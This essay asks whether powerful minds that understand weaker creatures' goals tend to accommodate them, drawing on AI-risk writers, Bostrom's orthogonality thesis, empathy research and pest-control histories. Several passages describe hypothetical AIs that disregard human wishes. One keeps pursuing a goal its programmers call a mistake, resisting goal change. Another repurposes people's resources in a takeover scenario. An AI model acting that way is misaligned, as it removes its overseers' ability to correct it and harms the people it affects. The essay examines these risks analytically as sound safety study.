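# How humans treat animals whose goals they understand, as evidence about indifferent superintelligence

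## The argument from how people treat animals

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work, including planning and predicting what people will do. Nobody has seen how one treats people, so writers who want to predict its behaviour often look at how humans, the most capable species on Earth, treat other species. If a superintelligence's relation to people were roughly like people's relation to ants, gorillas or pigs, the way people treat those animals would give some idea of what to expect.

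Since at least 1993, writers have compared how people treat animals with how a superintelligence might treat people, usually as a warning. The comparison can also be reassuring, because people protect some animals, occasionally at real expense. Either way, it raises the question of whether powerful minds in general, when they know what a weaker creature wants, tend to let the creature have some of it.

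### Where the comparison comes from

In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass every intellectual activity of the cleverest human. He called it the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought Good had not pursued the disturbing part. He wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees".

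Vinge returned to animals when he asked how bad the outcome could be, and thought human extinction was perhaps not the most frightening possibility. "Think of the different ways we relate to animals", he wrote, and imagined minds of roughly human ability kept as components of larger ones, some used only to process signals. He also recalled Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors". Vinge could not say what a powerful being would gain by following it. Yet he thought that if people managed to follow it, their treatment of weaker creatures might be some evidence of how plausible such kindness is in this universe, including from stronger minds.

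Yudkowsky (2008), an AI theorist, gave the best-known statement of the danger, which doesn't mention animals. In a chapter for the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that an unfriendly AI would neither hate people nor love them, but could use their atoms for something else. Some years later he made the same point to the economist Bryan Caplan, who published it (Caplan 2016). In that version, a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, bears people no ill will, but it would make fewer paperclips if it left them alive.

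In October 2015, Stephen Hawking used ants to illustrate the risk from AI while answering readers' questions on Reddit. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) republished the exchange. A teacher of AI had complained that the press made Hawking sound afraid of evil machines. Hawking agreed that this was a misreading and said that the real risk was competence. He wrote that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, but if an anthill is in the area to be flooded, "too bad for the ants". In another answer, he explained that a machine without malice might still get in people's way because surviving and holding more resources will help it reach whatever goal it has, and some of those resources now belong to people.

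The comparison with gorillas stresses dependence rather than accident. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it near the start of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The Oxford Martin School (2014) summarised the idea when it announced the book: for many species, what people do now matters more to their future than anything the animals do, and a superintelligence would have the same power over people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later called this the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage that the AI safety researcher Emmons quotes at length. Russell writes that the ancestors of the gorilla accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans some ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent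 than they are.

In *Homo Deus* (2016), the historian Yuval Noah Harari advised anyone wondering how super-intelligent cyborgs might treat ordinary people to start by investigating how humans treat their less intelligent "animal cousins" (quoted on Quotewise). He admitted that the analogy was imperfect but called it "the best archetype we can actually observe rather than just imagine". According to a 2016 review in Prospect, the implication is that a new super-species might treat people as people treat domesticated animals.

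These comparisons do not all describe the same fate. Hawking's engineer has no use for ants; they happen to live where the water will go. A farmer has a great deal of use for pigs and keeps them alive, in large numbers, for that reason. Gorillas are neither much in the way nor much use, and their survival turns on whether people choose to leave them some forest. A further difference is how much the stronger party needs to know. The engineer can flood the valley without learning anything about ants, whereas nobody can run a pig farm without some grasp of what pigs eat, fear and do. (Ants raise another difficulty, which Katja Grace took up in her essay "We Don't Trade with Ants": people cannot talk to them.)

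The comparisons also mix a claim about power with a claim about conduct. Russell's gorilla problem mainly concerns power: the more intelligent party ends up in control. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, disputes that this follows from intelligence as such. Chimpanzees share their range with lions and leopards, which kill them fairly often, and their intelligence has not given them control of the local ecosystem. On this view, something sets humans apart from every other animal, and several commenters proposed the ability to accumulate knowledge over generations. Whether AI will cross a similar divide is a separate dispute. The question of conduct is how the stronger party, once it has control, treats the creatures in its power.

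### One record, opposite lessons

People who expect the worst from superintelligence have plenty to cite. According to Nautilus, humans raise and kill more than 200 billion vertebrates a year, about 25 for every person alive, in crowded conditions that don't suit the animals' nature. Pessimists can also cite the species that people have driven extinct, often unintentionally.

An optimist can point instead to nature reserves, hunting bans and laws against cruelty. Discussing Bostrom's example, the physicist Gleiser (2014) noted the tension between the poachers who kill gorillas and the people who work to preserve them, and asked whether humans would one day depend on the goodwill of machines in the same way.

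*Are We Their Chimps?*, another LessWrong essay, develops the hopeful reading. It predicts that a sufficiently capable AI with a broad knowledge of the world will come to identify with humans as its forerunners, much as people feel some kinship with chimpanzees, and that shared memories will strengthen the bond. On this view, the AI will also want to preserve itself and, because it counts humans as in some sense part of what it is, will want to preserve them too. Developers would still have to build the system well, but it could come to behave well without their writing in particular values.

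A reader replied that chimpanzees do not have many rights. The essayist answered with Jane Goodall, the primatologist who spent her life working for chimpanzees. The reader doubted that exceptional intelligence was the reason she did so, since leading mathematicians do not reliably become conservationists. When told that most people, including highly intelligent ones, care little about the rights of chimpanzees, the essayist answered that people have limited attention and must choose what to care about, and that a superintelligence might escape that limit. A reader countered that people care far more about other things, and would trade away the animals' welfare, numbers and freedom to get them. The essayist found this circular. The two sides could agree about how people treat chimpanzees but disagree about why. A mind with more attention might do better if people neglect chimpanzees for lack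 of attention, but more attention would not help if the neglect comes from caring little.

Part of the dispute over Harari's comparison is about ethics rather than prediction. A review of his book in the online magazine spiked, also titled *Homo Deus* (2016), objects that human life is worth more than a pig's because humans can think abstractly and picture their ends before acting, not because they are more powerful. That may be a good reason for a superintelligence to treat people better than people treat pigs, but it is not evidence about whether one would.

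### Four terms

Ordinary words such as "respect" and "understanding" blur the distinctions that matter here, so four terms need fixed meanings.

Understanding a creature means knowing what it wants and fears well enough to predict its behaviour, but this doesn't imply sympathy for it. An angler who knows what trout eat in May, where they rest and which shadows scare them understands trout in this sense, and uses that knowledge to hook them.

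Accommodation means changing one's own plans, at some sacrifice, so that another creature gets more of what it wants. A householder who finds a robin's nest in the hedge accommodates the robins by leaving the hedge untrimmed until the chicks have flown. People can do this for the animal's sake or for their own. A dairy farmer who treats a lame cow only because lame cows give less milk will stop when treatment is no longer profitable.

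Indifference to a creature means giving its interests no weight for their own sake, without wishing it harm. Most drivers, for example, have nothing against the insects that die on their windscreens, but do not slow down to spare them.

Chess gives some sense of how far a superintelligence would surpass humans. A chess program on an ordinary phone can beat any human player, and the loser often cannot say where the game went wrong. A superintelligence would have a similar lead in nearly everything that takes thought, including predicting what a human opponent was about to try.

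### The argument in steps

With these terms the hopeful argument looks like this:

1. A superintelligence will understand what people want.
2. A mind that understands a weaker creature's goals will, to some degree, accommodate them. (This is the premise under test.)
3. Even a small degree of accommodation by a superintelligence would leave people with a tolerable future, because what people need is a tiny part of what it could command.
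4. So people can expect a tolerable future under a superintelligence, even if its makers failed to give it the goals they intended.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, since the ability to predict people is part of what superintelligence means. The claim about small degrees has been debated separately, including by the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, who argued over whether an AI would spare people even a trillionth of its resources. The argument depends mostly on the step from understanding people's goals to accommodating them. In the discussion of *Are We Their Chimps?* the essayist hoped that the most powerful minds would have a very accurate picture of the world. A reader agreed that they would, but asked why this should make anyone optimistic, since such minds would be well placed to arrange the world, including people, as they liked.

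Humans have great power over other species and understand at least some of them well. If understanding tends to produce accommodation, humans should already be accommodating those species. Pessimists point to farms, where people know what pigs want and confine them anyway, and argue that a superintelligence could know what people want and treat them the same way. Optimists point to wildlife reserves instead. Both then have to show that what is true of humans would also be true of a machine, and Harari's remark about an imperfect analogy applies to both.

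### Knowing and caring

Many AI theorists would reject the premise without examining the evidence from animals, because they think what a mind knows is separate from what it wants. Bostrom (2012) gave the standard statement of this view in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, a mind at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence might, for example, devote itself to counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows for minor exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

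Bostrom offers several replies to the objection that a mind so intelligent would discover that harming people is wrong, and would stop. He first cites David Hume, who held that a belief, even about what is good, moves nobody to act without a desire. He then argues that the thesis can survive even if Hume was mistaken. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring beliefs that motivate by themselves. It might even be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

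Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man knows he will suffer but doesn't care. The man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a future Tuesday. He knows that an operation on Tuesday will hurt, and when Tuesday comes he will mind the pain as much as anyone. But when he plans ahead, he always prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on another day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, and uses the example only to show that such a man could be an excellent planner who forecasts the pain accurately but doesn't change his plans because of it.

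AI safety writers often tell a story in which someone asks a genie to fulfil their values and the result is a disaster. The genie may have understood the wish perfectly and not cared, rather than misunderstood it, lacked the power to grant it or hated the person who made it. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a LessWrong discussion, a participant explains Yudkowsky's view with the example of an AI that has the goal of making humans happy and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. When people protest, the AI understands that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake, but it carries on because its goals don't include doing what its programmers meant.

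Timing makes this worse, because programmers or a training process shape an AI's goals before it understands people well. Bostrom argues that an agent usually has a reason to keep its final goals, since it is less likely to achieve them if it lets them change. He notes exceptions, such as an agent that might change its goals to win the trust of partners, or one that might already want to become motivated by compassion. In the second case, though, the agent cared about compassion to some degree from the start.

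A sceptic about AI danger can accept much of this. When Yudkowsky asked Caplan which premises he denied, Caplan found a lot of the orthogonality statement too full of jargon to judge, but agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

The orthogonality thesis implies that a mind could understand people and care nothing for them, but not that such minds are common. Bostrom describes several ways to predict what a particular superintelligence will want, including knowing what its designers aimed for and whether they succeeded, and, for an AI copied directly from a human brain, expecting it to inherit human motives. The premise tested here is that, in the minds that actually arise, understanding tends to bring some accommodation. Because this is a claim about a tendency, a single case can't refute or establish it, whether that case is an indifferent genie in a thought experiment or Jane Goodall's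 care for chimpanzees.

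## What would show that understanding leads to accommodation

The same case can often have opposite explanations. A town that stops poisoning an animal and fences it out instead may have come to care about the animal, or may just have found a cheap fence. A small model helps distinguish these explanations.

### A model of cost and concern

Suppose an agent, which could be a person, a town or a machine, chooses whichever action has the highest value of

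V + λW

Here V is the agent's own gain, W is the animal's welfare, and λ is the agent's concern, the weight it gives to the animal's interests for their own sake. A loss to the agent makes V negative, and harm to the animal makes W negative. An indifferent agent has λ = 0. An agent with λ = 1 minds a unit of harm to the animal as much as a unit of loss to itself.

Knowledge can improve the agent's estimate of V or W, or reveal new options. None of these changes λ. The dispute is over whether learning about an animal also changes λ.

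The numbers below are invented because no scale exists for rat welfare. The economist Francis Edgeworth argued in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) that mathematics can still be useful when people know only that one condition is more pleasant than another.

Suppose the owner of a grain store has rats and doesn't care what happens to them. Sealing the building costs $100, while poisoning the rats costs $120 because they avoid the bait and the owner has to keep trying. The owner seals the building, and the rats go elsewhere. Then researchers learn why rats avoid the bait and make one they will eat. Poisoning now costs $40, so the owner poisons them. Better knowledge of rats has led the owner to kill them instead of shutting them out, with no change in the owner's attitude toward them.

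To see how much concern for the rats would reverse this, suppose that poisoning does them 50 units of harm and sealing does none. Sealing then scores −100 and poisoning scores −40 − 50λ, so sealing wins only if λ exceeds 1.2. An owner who minded the rats' suffering as much as the expense (λ = 1) would still use the poison, although before the discovery even an owner with no concern for the rats would have chosen sealing.

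Understanding beavers can make it worthwhile to accommodate them, even for a county indifferent to their welfare. Suppose a county spends 100 a year trapping beavers that keep flooding a road. Someone who has studied how beavers build dams then designs a pipe that prevents the flooding and costs 30 a year. A county that gives no weight to harm to the beavers (λ = 0) installs the pipe, and the beavers stay. This is instrumental accommodation, like the dairy farmer's care for lame cows, and it lasts only while the pipe costs less than trapping. If a better trap cut the cost of trapping to 20, the indifferent county would go back to trapping. Even then, a county with λ above 0.2 would keep the pipe if trapping did 50 units of harm.

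Real rat and beaver control is more complicated than this, and farmers face a similar calculation, which the agricultural economist John McInerney drew as a curve on which better welfare pays up to a point and then costs money. But in every case, an agent spares the animal when the extra cost of doing so is less than λ, the weight it gives to harm to the animal, times the harm avoided. For an indifferent agent, λ = 0, so that product is zero however great the harm, and the agent can learn exactly how much an animal suffers without treating it any differently.

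Learning about the harm can change what an agent does if the agent already has some concern. Suppose the owner of the grain store has λ = 1 and uses the new poison, believing that it does 50 units of harm. If the owner learns that it does 80, sealing the store becomes the better choice, because 80 is more than the extra 60 that sealing costs. Neighbours might think the owner had become kinder, although λ has not changed.

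### Three rival hypotheses

Understanding may raise concern, so that λ grows as people learn what an animal wants and fears. If so, they should be willing to give up more to spare it, even when they get nothing in return. This should also happen to people who learned about the animal for some other reason, so trappers and exterminators, who know their animals well, should on average care more about them than they did when they started the job.

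Another view is that understanding is a neutral tool. On this view, understanding doesn't change λ, and what people do with new knowledge depends on how much they already care about the animals and what each option costs. Some discoveries will lead people to save animals and others will lead people to kill them. The treatment of animals people care little about should change when prices change.

Concern may also come first and lead people to study the animal. Like the hypothesis that understanding raises concern, this predicts that the best-understood animals will often be the best treated. But here the concern should appear before the knowledge, and teaching people about an animal they had no interest in should do little to improve how they treat it.

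All three could be partly true. The strongest evidence that understanding raises concern would come from people who learned about an animal for reasons unrelated to liking it, and who then spared it more often even though sparing it was still more expensive. Even then, researchers would have to check whether these people had only corrected a mistaken belief about how much the animal suffered.

The difference matters for a superintelligence that starts with no concern for people. If understanding raises concern, the superintelligence might come to care about people. If understanding is a neutral tool, the superintelligence would remain indifferent and would leave people alone only where that suited it. If concern has to come first, it might still study people closely because they were useful or in the way, but this would not make it care about them.

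### Singer's expanding circle

Peter Singer makes the best philosophical case that understanding increases concern for others in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He compares reasoning to an escalator because people who step on can't know where they will get off. Early humans who cut notches in sticks to count had no idea that counting would lead to square roots. Singer thinks ethics developed in a similar way. Someone who takes nuts that another member of the tribe has gathered, but lets nobody take theirs, will have to explain why the two cases differ. "Because it benefits me" will not persuade the others, so they need a reason that the whole group could accept.

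Once people accept that their own interests count no more than their neighbours', they can ask why their tribe's interests should count more than another tribe's, and they have already rejected answers like "because it's mine". Singer extends the argument to every creature that is sentient, meaning it can have experiences that feel good or bad. He stops there because nothing anyone does can matter to a thing that feels nothing. He concludes that similar interests, such as avoiding pain, deserve equal weight, not that a mouse's life is worth as much as a person's.

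Singer cited some history in support. France abolished its ban on inheritance by foreigners in 1790, partly restored it under Napoleon, and dropped it again in 1819. Versions of the golden rule appear in Jewish, Chinese, Indian and Stoic thought, which would be odd if ethics came only from an evolved loyalty to kin and allies. He expected rational, social beings even in a remote galaxy to tend towards impartiality, though he allowed that the forces holding them back might be much stronger than those holding us back.

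There are other explanations for the history. The sociologist Edward Westermarck thought the circle of moral concern widened because people's sympathies grew as their communities grew from villages into nations. Singer accepts this as part of the explanation. He also takes seriously Hume's view that reason only serves desires, which is close to the neutral-tool hypothesis. Some swindlers reason brilliantly, and Singer notes that 94 percent of people in Britain did not give blood, though many of them reasoned as well as the donors.

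Singer replies that a tool can change what its user wants. People built cars to get to places, then found they liked going for a drive. In the same way, people who learn to justify themselves impartially may come to dislike acting against their own arguments. But he admits that this dislike often loses to older desires, and that someone who preached impartiality while privately putting himself first would not be inconsistent. He thinks most people have too much natural sympathy and too many ties to others to live like that. A mind without sympathy or ties would not be held back in this way.

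In an afterword to the 2011 edition, Singer withdrew part of the argument. In 1981 he had reasoned from the fact that one's own interests are one set among many to the conclusion that they are no more important than other people's. He no longer thought he could make that step, because the conclusion is a judgement of value. He was drawn instead to Parfit's view that there are objective truths about what people have reason to do, though a person can recognise such a reason and still not be moved by it.

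Singer's escalator also depends on a different kind of understanding from the one at issue here. People move along it because they have to justify themselves to others and because they notice when their principles conflict. A rat-catcher can learn everything about where rats sleep and what they eat without doing either.

### Two kinds of empathy

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone else thinks or feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling something in response. Cognitive empathy is close to understanding in the sense used here. Affective empathy is closer to concern, but it also includes the distress that makes some people look away.

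Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010), in *Feeling, caring, knowing*, tested whether boys can understand what others think without caring how they feel, and the reverse. They compared 96 boys aged 9 to 16, including 21 with psychopathic tendencies and 21 with autism. In one task, a boy hides chocolate, not knowing that a girl is watching through the window, and the children say where he thinks she will look for it. The boys with psychopathic tendencies did about as well as the comparison group on tasks like this, but said they would care less about the feelings of someone they had hurt. The autistic boys had more trouble working out what others thought, but reported as much concern for victims as the comparison group. Boys who behaved badly without psychopathic tendencies showed neither pattern.

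The evidence that psychopaths understand other people but feel nothing for them is mixed. Burghart, Sahm and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy*, cite two meta-analyses that found deficits in both cognitive empathy (understanding what others feel) and affective empathy (sharing those feelings), with slightly larger deficits in affective empathy. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* (2026) cites work by Larsen and colleagues that found no consistent empathy deficits in psychopathy.

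Narcissism may be a better example. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) pooled 14 studies covering 5,328 people without psychiatric diagnoses. More narcissistic people had somewhat lower affective empathy (a correlation of −0.13) but no significant difference in cognitive empathy. The effect is small, and many of the measures were self-report questionnaires. Still, these studies give some reason to think that understanding what others feel doesn't guarantee caring about it. The autistic boys suggest that people can also care about others' feelings without being especially good at recognizing them.

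Other experiments give more support to the idea that understanding raises concern. In the randomised experiment *Good reasons for bad behavior* (2024), average scores for empathic concern rose from about 27 to 42 among people who read or wrote a story about a fictitious pregnant woman, compared with a rise from 29 to 31 among those who wrote about something unrelated. *Building long-term empathy* (2018) describes a study by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues in which people who took the perspective of one person with AIDS, or of one convicted criminal, became more positive about that person's whole group.

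But information alone may not lead to accommodation. *Emotion regulation of others' positive and negative emotions* describes another of Batson's studies, in which everyone listened to a radio interview with a person in serious need. Participants told to imagine the person's feelings felt more empathy than those told to stay detached, although both groups heard about the same need. In later experiments, participants chose who would get the more desirable of two tasks. Imagining the other person's feelings made them more likely to give it away, but imagining themselves in that person's place did not. A pest controller who works out what a rat will do next may be more like the detached listeners.

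All these participants were also humans thinking about other humans, and most people already have some concern for others. The experiments show that attention can strengthen that concern or bring it out, but they can't show that attention would create concern in a mind that had none.

More concern for a creature doesn't always lead people to keep it alive. In *Empathy affects tradeoffs between life's quality and duration* (2019), people who took the perspective of someone who was suffering felt more empathy but were less keen to save that person's life, apparently because they wanted the suffering to end. Pet owners sometimes have a sick dog put down for the same reason. So counting which animals live is a poor way to measure people's concern for them.

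### Traps in the historical record

There are far more historical cases than laboratory ones, and they involve real animals and real money. But nobody assigned people at random to learn about wolves or whales, so the effects of several other factors can be mistaken for the effect of understanding.

Caring about an animal or protecting it may lead people to understand it, rather than the other way round. People study animals they love, and protected animals are easier to watch. Something similar may happen with empathy questionnaires. Shukla and Upadhyay cite a meta-analysis which found that people's reports of their own empathy reflect how much they want to empathise rather than how good they are at it.

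Wealth is another confounder, because countries that grow richer can pay for both more zoologists and more nature reserves. In the model, suppose the owner of the grain store becomes rich enough to mind each unit of expense half as much. The extra 60 for sealing the building then feels like 30, and the concern needed to spare the rats falls from 1.2 to 0.6. An owner with λ = 1 would switch from poison to sealing without learning anything or caring more. An owner with λ = 0 would keep using poison at any level of wealth, as long as it was cheaper.

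Extinct species also drop out of the sample. Suppose people came to understand twenty species well, wiped out ten of them and protected six of the rest. A study of the survivors would show people protecting six in ten of the species they understand, when the true figure is six in twenty. But if people destroyed most of the missing species before learning much about them, leaving those species out makes understanding look less protective than it was, because it hides cases where people wiped out animals they didn't understand.

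Finally, it is easy to pick cases that fit the expected conclusion, such as whales for an optimist or pigs for a pessimist. The end date matters too, since a history of whaling that stops in 1950 would look very different from one that stops in 1990. A fairer test would choose cases by a rule before anyone looked at the outcomes, for instance by taking every pest whose behaviour researchers worked out in a given period and recording what people did to it next.

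## Case histories of pest control

The pest campaigns that historians and government agencies have recorded in detail are unrepresentative, because people tend to write up large programmes that worked. This favours cases where knowledge helped people kill the animals. Pests are still useful for examining whether understanding an animal makes people care about it, because people usually study pests to reduce their numbers, so concern rarely comes first, and the researchers often end up knowing the animal better than anyone else.

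### Rats

Rats are hard to poison because they eat cautiously. A rat usually avoids an unfamiliar food, or even an unfamiliar box, for some days. When it does eat the food, it may take only a little, and if it falls ill and recovers, it avoids that food afterwards. Exterminators call this bait shyness. *Impact of the Aversive Effects of Drugs on Their Use and Abuse* describes early experiments by Rzóska, whose rats refused a bait that had made them ill but readily ate the same poison in a different food.

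Curt Richter, a biologist at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, was studying the genetics of people's ability to taste a chemical called phenylthiourea. According to Anstead (2020), in *History, Rats, Fleas, and Opossums. II*, he noticed that the chemical killed rats but that they wouldn't eat much of it. DuPont made 200 related compounds for him. The best, ANTU, was a hundred times as toxic to brown rats as red squill, a common poison of the time, and rats apparently could not taste it. *Rat Pack*, a 2024 New Yorker article, adds that the American wartime research office took an interest because it feared that the Axis powers would use rats to spread disease.

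In October 1942, Baltimore's mayor put up $5,000 for a trial on 200 city blocks, according to History News Network's *Rats Are as Bad as Human Beings in Some Ways*. Between May 1943 and August 1945, Richter's teams treated 6,960 blocks, and he estimated that more than a million rats died. But Kelty, in *The Ecological Origins and Consequences of the Rodent Bait Station*, calls Richter's promotion of the rat poison ANTU a failure in Baltimore, because rats became resistant and residents disliked having such a toxic substance around.

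In Oxford, the ecologist Charles Elton switched his research group to rat control when the war began. His colleague R. M. Ranson designed a wooden bait box around the way a rat moves. The rat entered at ground level through a short tunnel, climbed a step and turned past a baffle, a route that kept out dogs, hens and children. Moving the box even a few inches could put the rats off, so the group filled it with harmless food until the rats were used to it. The rats began to shelter and store food in the boxes, where Ranson found bread and butter, an empty cigarette packet and a government form about pigs. For a while the boxes gave the rats food and shelter, both of which they wanted, and then the group put in poison.

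The Oxford group also worked out that a poison should act slowly, which one of its members, Dennis Chitty, called "the most valuable property a poison could have". A fast poison makes a rat ill before it has eaten a fatal dose, and a survivor won't touch that bait again. With a slow poison, the rat feels nothing until it has eaten enough to kill it.

American chemists developed warfarin, an anticoagulant, in 1948 from a substance in mouldy clover. Rats eat it over several days and then bleed to death internally. They did not learn to avoid the bait, and a lethal dose cost four cents. Anstead reports that the share of premises with rats in one rural Alabama county fell from 60 percent to 14 percent after a warfarin campaign. By the 1980s anticoagulants made up 95 percent of the rat poison used in the United States. *Anticoagulant Rodenticides, Islands, and Animal Welfare Accountancy* describes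 how some rats inherited resistance to the early anticoagulants and manufacturers brought out stronger ones in the 1970s. The stronger compounds build up in the hawks, owls and mountain lions that eat poisoned rats. *Anticoagulant rodenticides and wildlife introduction* reports that regulators often permit these poisons even after finding that they fail environmental limits, because people want rodents controlled and have few good alternatives.

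Rats and mice learn which foods are safe partly by smelling them on one another's breath. In a 2015 experiment, mice sniffed a food odour together with a natural chemical that triggers this learning. They then preferred food with that odour even when it contained warfarin (*Chemostimuli for guanylyl cyclase-D-expressing olfactory sensory neurons promote the acquisition of preferences*).

Ecologists studying rats in Baltimore after 1945 found that a population reduced by 85 to 95 percent returned to its old size within 15 to 44 months, which was evidence against relying on poison. By the early 1950s many American cities were putting more effort into clearing rubbish and sealing buildings. These measures still harmed the rats, which lost their food and homes. Rat-proofing also cost more at first, at about $80 per building in the mid-1940s compared with about $11 for a poisoning campaign. A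 town that poisoned once a year would take about seven years to spend as much as it would have on proofing.

If understanding an animal's goals makes people more concerned for it, exterminators should show that concern. In 2019 Kelty attended a school for pest controllers that taught them how to think like a rat. One experienced professional told him that the trade had become "soul-stealing work". He was complaining that filling poison boxes on a monthly contract had replaced the skill of tracking and trapping rats, not expressing sympathy for them.

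### Goats in the Galápagos

Goats like company, and hunters use this to find the last ones. They catch a goat, fit it with a radio collar and release it. The collared animal, which hunters call a Judas goat, looks for other goats. The hunters follow the signal, shoot its companions and leave it alive to find more.

*Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* (Carrion, Donlan and colleagues, 2011) describes the largest use of the method. Project Isabela, run by the Galápagos National Park and the Charles Darwin Foundation, removed more than 140,000 feral goats from over 500,000 hectares for $10.5 million. The goats were stripping the vegetation that native animals depend on. On Santiago Island, hunters working mainly on foot with dogs killed 79,579 goats at an average of about $81 each. But the last thousand took a year and a half and cost $2 million, or $2,000 a goat, because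 a few survivors on a large island are very hard to find.

On Isabela Island, hunters first shot 55,657 goats from helicopters. Once goats had become scarce, the team released more than 700 Judas goats within three months. Many were "Mata Hari" goats, females sterilised and given hormones to keep them in heat for long periods so that males would come to them as well. Over 465 days, helicopter crews checked on the Judas goats 5,470 times and shot 3,439 feral goats they found with them, plus 1,085 others they came across on the way. The campaign killed 62,818 goats in two years at about $65 each. It cost $9 per hectare, compared with $110 on Santiago, though much of the saving came from using helicopters.

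The project left 266 Judas goats alive on Isabela to help detect any other surviving goats. It spared them for as long as they were useful, which is purely instrumental accommodation.

The people who planned this wanted to save native species, so they weren't indifferent to animals in general. The endangered Galápagos rail, a small ground bird, has since recovered on several islands. Conservationists kill many other introduced animals for the same reason. The planners used their understanding of goats to protect other animals, and it may have made the killing more thorough.

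### Screwworm flies

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals. The larvae eat living flesh, and an untreated animal can die within one or two weeks. A female generally mates only once. In the mid-twentieth century, Edward Knipling and Raymond Bushland, entomologists at the US Department of Agriculture, worked out that people could exploit this by getting females to mate with sterile males, because those females would lose their only chance to breed.

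The Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* (2026) describes how the sterile insect technique works. Factories rear millions of flies and expose the pupae to enough gamma radiation to sterilise them, but not so much that they can't fly and compete for mates. Aircraft then scatter the sterile insects over the infested area. A wild female that mates with a sterile male lays eggs that never hatch, and if sterile males greatly outnumber wild ones, each generation is smaller than the last. The factories can't separate the sexes cheaply, so they also release sterile females, which don't help and may distract the males.

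The United States declared itself free of the fly in 1966, except for Texas, which followed in 1982. The campaign then moved south through Mexico and Central America to the Darién Gap in Panama, where continual releases of sterile flies kept South American screwworms from coming back. This barrier cost about $20 million a year in American money and protected North America's cattle, as well as its deer and dogs.

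In 2023 the fly got through. Nobody has established why, but the number of cattle in Darién had roughly doubled since 2006, and some researchers suspect that decades of factory breeding had made the sterile males less attractive to wild females. The fly reached southern Mexico in November 2024. In May 2025 the United States stopped live cattle imports from Mexico for the second time and began paying to convert a Mexican fruit-fly plant to breed screwworms. The first American case of the outbreak was a calf in Zavala County, Texas, on June 3, 2026. *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026) reported 116 confirmed cases in animals by early November. *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge* (Charles, 2026) reported more than 100 in November alone. By comparison, the country had 95,000 cases in 1972.

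Davies (2026) noted in *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* that a shortage of sterile flies has slowed the response. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) produced about 500 million a week during the campaigns of the 1960s and 1970s. In the summer of 2026 it had about 100 million a week, all from Panama. The converted Mexican plant should add as many as 100 million a week, and a new plant in Texas, due to open in April 2027, as many as 300 million. Between late 2023 and May 2026, USDA committed about $1 billion in emergency money to fighting the fly, including $726 million for the Texas plant.

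Some scientists now want to make the screwworm extinct. In *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Science, 2025), Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues asked when people might be justified in wiping out a species on purpose. Researchers have bred a screwworm strain whose females die unless they get an antibiotic. Fertile males of this strain, released into the wild, would pass the fatal trait to their daughters. A gene drive, a genetic change that nearly all offspring inherit, could spread the trait through many generations. Most of Kaebnick's group thought extinction would be acceptable for the screwworm, partly because it makes other animals suffer. They were more hesitant about malarial mosquitoes, since people might be able to eliminate the malaria parasite and leave the mosquito. None of them would accept a real risk of making rats or house mice extinct worldwide, even to save island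 birds.

Their case against extinction rested on the value of a species and its place in nature, not on anything a fly might want. This may be reasonable, since a fly may have no experiences that matter to it, but it means that a group with many ethicists could debate a species' existence without giving any weight to the flies' interests. The group admitted that a dislike of parasites might be influencing people's judgement. In The Hastings Center's *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species*, members added that economic interest alone would not be enough to justify extinction. Kaebnick has argued that each case must be decided separately so that such decisions stay rare.

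### Wolves

Wolves are a better test than rats because people's treatment of them has changed direction more than once. In the early twentieth century the US Biological Survey, a government bureau of naturalists, knew as much about American wolves as anyone alive. Ranchers wanted wolves gone, and in 1907 Vernon Bailey, the Survey's chief field naturalist, published *Wolves in Relation to Stock, Game, and the National Forest Reserves*, which explained where wolves den and how to find the dens. Adults come back to the den each morning in spring, so a hunter who follows their tracks can kill a whole litter at once. Trappers also learned to set traps where wolves leave scent for each other and to bait the traps with wolf urine.

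Congress gave the Survey $125,000 in 1915 to hire its own hunters. In Yellowstone National Park, government employees killed at least 136 wolves between 1914 and 1926, and by about 1930 few wolves were left in the western states. Later in life Bailey invented traps meant to cause less pain, but he did not oppose killing predators.

From 1939 to 1941 the biologist Adolph Murie studied wolves in what is now Denali National Park in Alaska. He watched a family at its den and collected the skulls of 829 wild sheep, most of which had been very young, old or diseased when they died. In *The Wolves of Mount McKinley* (1944) he concluded that wolves took mainly the weaker sheep. The forester Aldo Leopold had campaigned to exterminate predators as a young man. In *A Sand County Almanac* (1949) he described shooting a wolf in Arizona decades earlier and reaching her in time to see "a fierce green fire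 dying in her eyes". He came to think that without wolves, deer multiplied until they had eaten the mountains bare.

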